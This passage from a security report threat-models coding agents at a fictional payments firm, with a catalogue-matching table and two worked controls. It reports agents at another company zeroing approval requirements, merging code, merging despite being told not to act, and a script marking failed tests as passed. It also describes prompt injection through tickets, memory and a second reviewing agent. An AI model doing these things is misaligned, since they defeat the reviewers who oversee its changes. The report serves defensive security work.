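Manji made the decision behind some of the lead account's approvals and left the decision to the agent in others, but nobody recorded which were which. Penhallow's query comparing requester with approver would have passed all 71, because the two accounts belonged to different people.

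Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting an approval only if a named person submits it with credentials that no agent can use. Bashi AI had not yet tried this. Penhallow could start by checking whether any developer's agent can submit an approval under that developer's name.

The other two engineers' approvals also relied on more than their own reading of the code. One told Manji that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, and the engineer then checked their findings and decided. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure first, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer at Penhallow who has a condition should request changes and approve only after someone has made them.

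Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could examine only those from 14 September onwards. If Penhallow wants transcripts to support a year of audit records, it has to copy them elsewhere before they are deleted.

### More access than any task needed

The service accounts in the finance deployment were over-broad because the company's access system was designed for employees with fixed job duties and could not limit an account to one agent's task. The team therefore gave the agents production-level accounts.

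*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar problem with nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated, and could execute shell commands. Some did research and development work with access to GitHub, which makes them fairly close to Penhallow's coding agent. Maiti sorts the risks into six domains and maps each to the HIPAA Security Rule.

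| Risk domain | What could go wrong | HIPAA provisions (45 CFR) |
|---|---|---|
| Credential exposure | Other programs on the machine read the agent's keys | 164.312(a) |
| Execution abuse | The agent runs harmful commands or alters another agent's settings | 164.312(a), 164.308(a)(4) |
| Network egress | The agent sends patient data to an attacker | 164.312(e) |
| Prompt integrity | The agent follows hidden instructions or believes a false identity | 164.312(a), 164.308(a)(5) |
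| Database access | The agent gives patient records to someone with no right to them | 164.312(b) |
| Fleet drift | A protection reaches some machines and not others | 164.308(a)(8) |

A hospital can use this mapping to organise its paperwork, but the mapping doesn't establish that a given control satisfies the law. Paragraph 164.308(a)(5), for example, concerns security training for staff, which won't stop a model from following hidden instructions.

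The company also used an agent to audit the others. It logged in to all nine machines and looked for exposed keys, loose file permissions and differences in settings. In the only dated audit, on 11 March 2026, it found four high-severity problems on three machines, including 12 keys (one a GitHub token) in one machine's start-up file and credential files that any user of the machine could read. The company fixed all four that day. Four medium-severity findings about scattered credential files were still open.

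These problems persisted despite earlier fixes. In February the company had tightened the permissions on credential files in its standard machine image, the template for new machines, and on 9 March it issued a further update. Two days later the audit still found exposed keys. A likely explanation is that a better template does little for keys that people have already left on existing machines. Penhallow should therefore search its running containers for exposed keys as well as fix the template.

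Maiti claims 90 days of results, but the dates in the report span only 36 days. In the abstract, Maiti claims that the defences cover all 11 cases in *Agents of Chaos*, but the main text puts the number at nine, and the accompanying table supports eight. The company was still moving to the full design, so the report can't show how well that design works.

That design includes a proxy, a separate program that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. The proxy would stop Penhallow's agent from copying the cloud key, but the agent could still send refunds unless the proxy blocked those requests. Maiti's network limits have a similar gap, because the research agents are allowed to contact GitHub, where an agent could publish a secret.

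At Bashi AI, agents could change the rules they worked under, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. If Penhallow only compares today's settings with the last approved version, it will miss a temporary change like that. It needs a log of every change to the settings, and agents should not have permission to change them.

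Bashi AI's written instructions gave little protection. An agent merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. Of 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, with no technical control to enforce them.

### What banks have published about coding agents

No bank, insurer or public body appears to have published a 2026 report on what auditors found when they examined its coding agents. The nearest report is from the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer with four AI agents took half the scheduled time to finish a project planned for four people. The reviewer accepted 90% of the AI-generated code at the first review. These results concern delivery and cost, not audit. A one-person team has nobody to approve its changes independently,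 so Penhallow would need a reviewer from outside the team.

Zafin, which sells software to banks, tested its own agent platform on 49 changes to its production code. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) report that staff estimated the platform reduced effort by an average of 53%. They also write that the governance controls "remained intact", but they don't report how anyone tested this or whether an auditor agreed. All six authors work for Zafin. Penhallow could still copy some of the design, such as giving each agent its own identity in the company directory and letting people review a task at intake, at the planning stage and at the end.

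Other accounts provide even less evidence. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes levels of human oversight for regulated companies, but its example bank is fictional. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that Stripe, a payment company, merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests each week after human review. This figure shows how widely a payment company can use agents, but not what the reviewers caught.

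The trade press gives some idea of banks' current policies. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), Goldman Sachs at first urged its bankers and traders to make their own apps with AI, but it now reserves the coding tools mostly for its engineers and quantitative analysts. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit.

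Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) relies on unnamed sources and covers banks' internal agents in general. After the Hugging Face break-in, some banks restricted their agents' credentials and limited how long they could run. One source also described keeping passwords and records out of the agents' reach and planning how to keep working if a bank has to shut an agent down. Penhallow's inventory covers credentials and records but has no entry for how long a session may run or how staff would stop one.

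More detailed findings probably exist but are private. For example, the audit records behind Guda and colleagues' report are confidential to the lender. Penhallow could ask its own assessor, in general terms, which faults keep appearing at other companies that use coding agents.

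## Checking the inventory against the catalogues

Penhallow's 22 inventory rows came from its own system, and the team can now compare them with the catalogues. Each row contains three threats (an attack, an accident and a gap in proof), which makes 66 to match. Each threat gets one of three verdicts:

- Enough: a catalogue entry describes the threat, and Penhallow could follow its advice without finding out anything more about its own system.
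- Local: an entry describes the threat, but the team can't use the advice until it adds facts about Penhallow.
- None: no entry describes the threat.

The team uses OWASP's lists for agents, language model applications, MCP and skills. It also uses OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the longer document behind the agentic top ten, which lists 17 threats (T1 to T17). ATLAS would add detail about attacks, but it doesn't cover accidents or proof.

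Two analysts can easily disagree about whether an inventory item matches a catalogue entry, so the team needs a test for each entry. The labelling rules that Kumar and colleagues wrote for their incident registry provide a test for each of the ten agentic risks. Their rule for tool misuse covers accidents, but OWASP's longer document defines it as something attackers cause. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake therefore counts as tool misuse only under Kumar and colleagues' rule. The team uses this broader definition.

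The headings are also unreliable. OWASP's announcement lists the Replit database deletion under rogue agents, but the longer document, updated the same month, lists it under supply chain attacks. The team therefore matches threats by what happens in each one and ignores the headings.

### The 66 verdicts

| Row | What Penhallow has | Closest entry | Attack | Accident | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
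| 1 | Customer email in a ticket | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Local | Local | None |
| 2 | Code and documents in the repository | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Local | None | None |
| 3 | Logs and test output | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Local | None | Enough |
| 4 | AGENTS.md | Supply chain compromise (T17) | Enough | Local | Local |
| 5 | Project settings and hooks | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Local | Local | Local |
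| 6 | Issue-tracker MCP server | Tool poisoning (MCP list) | Enough | Local | Enough |
| 7 | Refund skill with a script | Update drift (skills list) | Enough | Local | Enough |
| 8 | Developer's repository login | Identity spoofing (T9) | Local | Local | Local |
| 9 | Issue-tracker token | Scope creep (MCP list) | Local | Local | Local |
| 10 | Forgotten cloud key | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Local | Local | Local |
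| 11 | Deleting or overwriting files | Tool misuse (ASI02) | Local | Local | None |
| 12 | Sending live refunds | Excessive agency (language model list) | Local | Local | Local |
| 13 | Changing code that will deploy | Rogue agents (ASI10) | Local | Local | Local |
| 14 | Prompts to the model's provider | Sensitive information disclosure (language model list) | Local | Local | Local |
| 15 | Web requests from the container | Tool misuse (ASI02) | Local | Local | Local |
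| 16 | Check on each command | Overwhelming the human in the loop (T10) | Local | Local | None |
| 17 | Automatic build with secrets | Unexpected code execution (T11) | Enough | Local | None |
| 18 | One approval before deployment | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | Local | Local | None |
| 19 | Session log | Repudiation and untraceability (T8) | Enough | Enough | Local |
| 20 | Commit, approval and deployment history | Repudiation and untraceability (T8) | Enough | Local | Local |
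| 21 | Model and harness | Supply chain compromise (T17) | Local | None | Enough |
| 22 | Packages the agent installs | Supply chain compromise (T17) | Enough | Enough | Local |

The table shows only the closest entry for each row, though some verdicts rely on a second one.

| Verdict | Attack | Accident | Proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Local | 15 | 17 | 12 | 44 |
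| None | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

These counts come from one invented company and one analyst's judgements, so they don't measure how good the catalogues are. A second analyst would change some of the verdicts. For two-thirds of the threats, the catalogues supply a name but the team has to add local facts, which fits the shortage of specific guidance that Nguyen and colleagues found.

### Where the advice is enough

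Every attack in the inventory matches a catalogue entry. The advice is most complete where the attacker changes a file or an extension, because the same protection works in any company. For AGENTS.md (row 4), OWASP advises teams to put prompts and scripts under version control and peer review, like code. For tool descriptions and skills (rows 6 and 7), it advises digital signatures, which show whether a file has changed since it was approved. It also advises having a person check AI-generated code before it runs with elevated privileges. Penhallow can follow that advice in row 17 by leaving GitHub's approval step on.

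Advice on protecting logs also works almost anywhere. Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, applies OWASP's guidance for ASI09 to a personal project, an agent that answers questions about health data. The guidance includes tamper-proof records of what users asked and what the agent did, although the entry's title doesn't suggest this. Velida found that administrators could alter the records in both places where the project kept them, and recommends storage that allows nobody to change or delete a record.

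Signatures help less against a hostile update (row 21). AWS published the tampered version of Amazon Q, so a valid signature would only have confirmed that the malicious code came from AWS. Penhallow still has to work out what an update could reach on a developer's machine.

### Where Penhallow has to add the facts

Every attack and accident in rows 8 to 15, which cover credentials, effects and data that leaves, got the verdict "Local". Live refunds (row 12) show why. OWASP advises requiring explicit user approval when an agent's tools perform financial functions. An engineer at Penhallow who found no refund tool could mark the advice as not applicable and overlook the shell and the forgotten cloud key.

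The catalogues discuss hostile text in a ticket or log (rows 1 and 3) more than any other threat, but the team still needs facts about its own systems. It has to know that customers can read some ticket comments and that the "company name" field at checkout ends up in a log.

The catalogues' advice sometimes conflicts with another duty. OWASP recommends comprehensive logs that nobody can alter, but the card rules limit which prompt data Penhallow may store (row 14).

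### What no entry describes

The three accidents without an entry all involve genuine material. The agent copies an outdated routine (row 2), acts on an old error message (row 3) or receives a supplier's update that changes a default setting (row 21). The catalogues describe content that an attacker has corrupted or a model has invented, but they contain little about genuine content that has gone out of date.

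The catalogues cover the threats in the proof column better than the titles of the ten agentic risks suggest. The longer document has an entry, T8, on actions that nobody can trace, and one of its scenarios is an AI in a regulated industry that leaves an incomplete audit trail. As a result, the catalogues at least name 16 of the 22 threats in the column.

Three of the other six concern people. Penhallow could not prove whether an approver could see what a command would do (row 16), whether anyone read the code before the build ran it (row 17), or whether a person read the change before approving it (row 18). T8 covers only what the agent did. Manji matched each step of an approval at Bashi AI to the record that established it, and found no record for the decision to accept the change.

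The last three concern what caused a change, whether someone planted an insecure example or it was just old, and what a deleted file contained. A complete command log would not settle any of them, although a backup would settle the third.

Self-approval has no entry either. It wasn't in the original 22 rows because the team learned of it from the rules on change control. The nearest scenarios in OWASP's longer document involve a rogue agent that impersonates an approver or splits a transaction so that no person checks it. Neither describes a developer who approves work they asked an agent to do. A list of controls may help more here. Salomon and colleagues note that Agent Baseline, a draft set of security outcomes for agents from July 2026, includes independent approval among its controls.

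### What the inventory had missed

The team also has to check in the other direction, from the catalogues back to the inventory. OWASP provides six questions for this: does the agent plan its own steps, rely on stored memory, act through tools, depend on authentication, need people, or work with other agents? Penhallow would probably have answered no to the questions about memory and other agents, and both answers would have been wrong. The check adds five rows:

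- Row 23, saved memory (T1). A hostile instruction from a ticket could stay in the harness's memory and affect a session weeks after the ticket closes.
- Row 24, a second agent that reviews pull requests (T12). The coding agent writes the description and the reviewing agent reads it, so hostile text can pass from one to the other.
- Row 25, cost and capacity (T4). The agent could rerun a failing test until the build servers stall or the company's quota runs out.
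- Row 26, a developer who follows the agent's advice (T15). A hijacked agent could ask the developer to paste a command into their own terminal, where the harness checks nothing.
- Row 27, MCP servers that nobody has listed (the MCP list's "shadow MCP servers"). The inventory covers only the server that the team knew about.

Row 25 is slightly embarrassing. The team had already thought of that case when it went through the six STRIDE categories, but then left it out of the inventory because none of the nine lists covers capacity.

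The team found two gaps that neither the inventory nor this check revealed: the code editor and a way to stop a running session.

### Which should come first?

A team could instead start with a catalogue and then look for each threat in its own system. The main advantage is speed, since answering OWASP's six questions takes an hour or two. The answers also come with names that auditors and suppliers already know. OWASP's worked examples are less useful to Penhallow because they cover an office assistant, home security cameras and expense claims, but no coding agent.

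Starting from a catalogue also helps a team catch threats it might not think of itself. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three threat modelling methods on a system with four AI processes. Two of the methods identified prompt injection as a threat to all four processes, but the third did not identify it at all. Evidently, a team can draw the system carefully and still miss the best-known attack. All three methods gave limited help with agents' behaviour and with unsafe use of a model's output. The comparison measures the methods against OWASP's list, so it can't show any threats they found that the list omits.

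The danger is that the team stops at the end of the list. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) shows both the advantage and the danger. Gore started from the ten agentic risks, decided which applied to a coding agent on one developer's machine, and turned those into 23 simple tests. Working alone, Gore ran the tests on Codex, Claude Code and an open-source harness called Pi, with and without added controls. The final harness, whose added controls were a sandbox, a skill scanner and limits on the agent's tools, scored 100% after adjustment.

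That score covers only five of the ten risks, and none of the controls concerns records. Gore considered a sixth risk, human-agent trust exploitation, relevant but impossible for a lone researcher to test, and ruled out the other four. Gore excluded memory poisoning because such an agent supposedly has no long-term memory, reasoning that would have removed Penhallow's row 23. Gore also excluded rogue agents, taking that risk to require an agent that operates undetected across a whole environment. But OWASP's own example of the risk is a coding agent, and Gore reports that agents in the tests crossed system boundaries on their own.

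Starting with the inventory avoids this problem, because the team has to look at its own system before it can decide what applies. Penhallow found the cloud key and the checkout field this way. But it is slower, and the quality of the inventory depends on what the participants know. If none of them knows that a harness can save memory between sessions, the inventory won't include that memory.

The better order depends on what the team knows least about. A team that understands its system but has never seen a prompt injection could spend an hour on OWASP's six questions, then draw up the inventory without looking at the list. Penhallow's team already knew the main attacks and was wrong mostly about its own credentials and settings, so it did well to start with the inventory. A company with two analysts can have one start from the drawing and the other from a catalogue, then compare results.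 Whichever order it chooses, the team should write down a reason for every entry it rules out, as Gore did, so that a colleague can challenge the decision.

### Two finished entries

A verdict doesn't reduce risk until someone decides what to do about it. Salomon and colleagues propose a minimum record for this kind of exposure, and the table loosely follows it for the two most urgent items at Penhallow.

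| | Forgotten cloud key (rows 10 and 12) | Approval before deployment (row 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A hijacked or mistaken agent uses the key to send refunds, or an attacker copies the key | A developer approves a change that they asked an agent to make, or an agent submits an approval through a colleague's account |
| Effect | Money leaves and Penhallow can't get it back | A new refund limit goes live without an independent decision |
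| Existing gate | The check on each command, which may not recognise a script that calls the refund service | One approval from an account other than the author's |
| Missing evidence | The refund service records the key, but not the person or session behind it | Who asked for the change, and whether a person decided to approve it |
| Chosen control | Revoke the key, give containers short-lived credentials for the test service only, and block the live refund service from the containers | Require the requester's name on every change, and have a release manager approve changes that can move money, using a physical security key |
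| Owner | Head of platform | Head of engineering |
| Test | Try to reach the live refund service from inside a container, and separately try the old key from outside | Try to approve as the requester, try to approve from an agent session, and add a commit after approval; each attempt must fail to release the change |
| Review date | 15 January 2027 | 15 March 2027 |

The key needs two tests, one for each control. If the team tried the old key only from inside a container, the attempt would fail even if one of the controls was broken. The team should also search all the other containers, since they may hold keys too.

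Penhallow then has to find out whether anyone has already misused the key. It has been in the container since last spring, so the head of platform should look up every refund sent with it since then. If the log can't show who sent a refund, the entry should record that too.

After revoking the real key, the team can replace it in the container with a fake one that unlocks nothing and raises an alert when anyone tries it. Gore used similar decoys, called canaries, to get unambiguous test results. Gore also recorded a "mixed" result when the agent didn't obey a hostile instruction but the text still reached the model. Penhallow should record such cases too, because the next model might obey the instruction.

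The approval entry is harder to test because a person can follow the approval procedure without paying attention. Penhallow can at least check the basics for every merge. Manji wrote a short procedure to check that, before each merge, someone other than the author approved the exact version that was merged and the required test passed on that version. Checking 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company can run the check on a schedule.

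At Bashi AI, 24 of 332 merges failed this check while the approval rule was in use. In some cases agents had switched the rule off, and in others a merge script had recorded failed tests as passed. Once, an agent took less than a minute to merge a chain of pull requests through branches that the rule didn't protect. Penhallow should therefore run the check with a program that agents can't edit, and apply it to everything that reaches production.

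The same check would have passed the 71 merges whose only approval came from an agent using Manji's account, so Penhallow's entry adds the requester's name and the physical key. If the key requires a touch for each approval, an agent can't approve by itself. A touch doesn't show that the release manager read the change, so the head of engineering has to accept that remaining risk by name, with an expiry date for the acceptance.

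The extra approval will also slow urgent fixes. Penhallow can limit the delay by requiring the approval only for code that can move money and by naming a deputy release manager.

### When to reopen the threat model

Scheduled reviews are a fallback, because most of the changes that matter will happen between them. The team should reopen part of the threat model after any of five kinds of event.

| Event | How Penhallow would notice | What to reopen |
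|---|---|---|
| A new connector, such as an MCP server or skill | The monthly check of the harness's logs | Rows 6, 7, 9 and 27, and every path from the new content to an effect |
| A changed permission, credential or network rule | The log of changes to settings | Rows 5, 8 to 12 and 15 to 18 |
| An update to the agent or its model | The supplier's release notes and the recorded version | Rows 16, 21 and 23, and the tests in both finished entries |
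| A new release of a catalogue | A named person who follows each one | The nine threats with no entry, and any match whose entry has changed |
| An audit finding | The auditor's report | The row where it belonged, and any similar rows |

Coding agents can update every few days, so nobody will review the whole threat model each time. Penhallow can run the tests automatically after each update and have a person look only when a result changes.

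A permission can also change while its name stays the same. On 7 October, Bashi AI split its required test into several parallel jobs, but the rule still referred to a single test with the old name. A security test added the next day ran only after the merge, so it couldn't block anything. Neither change was visible in the rule, so Penhallow's log of settings should cover the files that define the tests.

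After a catalogue release, the team should check the entry numbers in the matching table and see whether a new entry fills one of the nine gaps.

The team should search most widely after an audit finding. If an assessor finds one change that its own requester approved, the team should check every other change since the last audit for the same problem. It should also work out why the inventory, the catalogues and the weekly check all missed it, and add a question that would have caught it.
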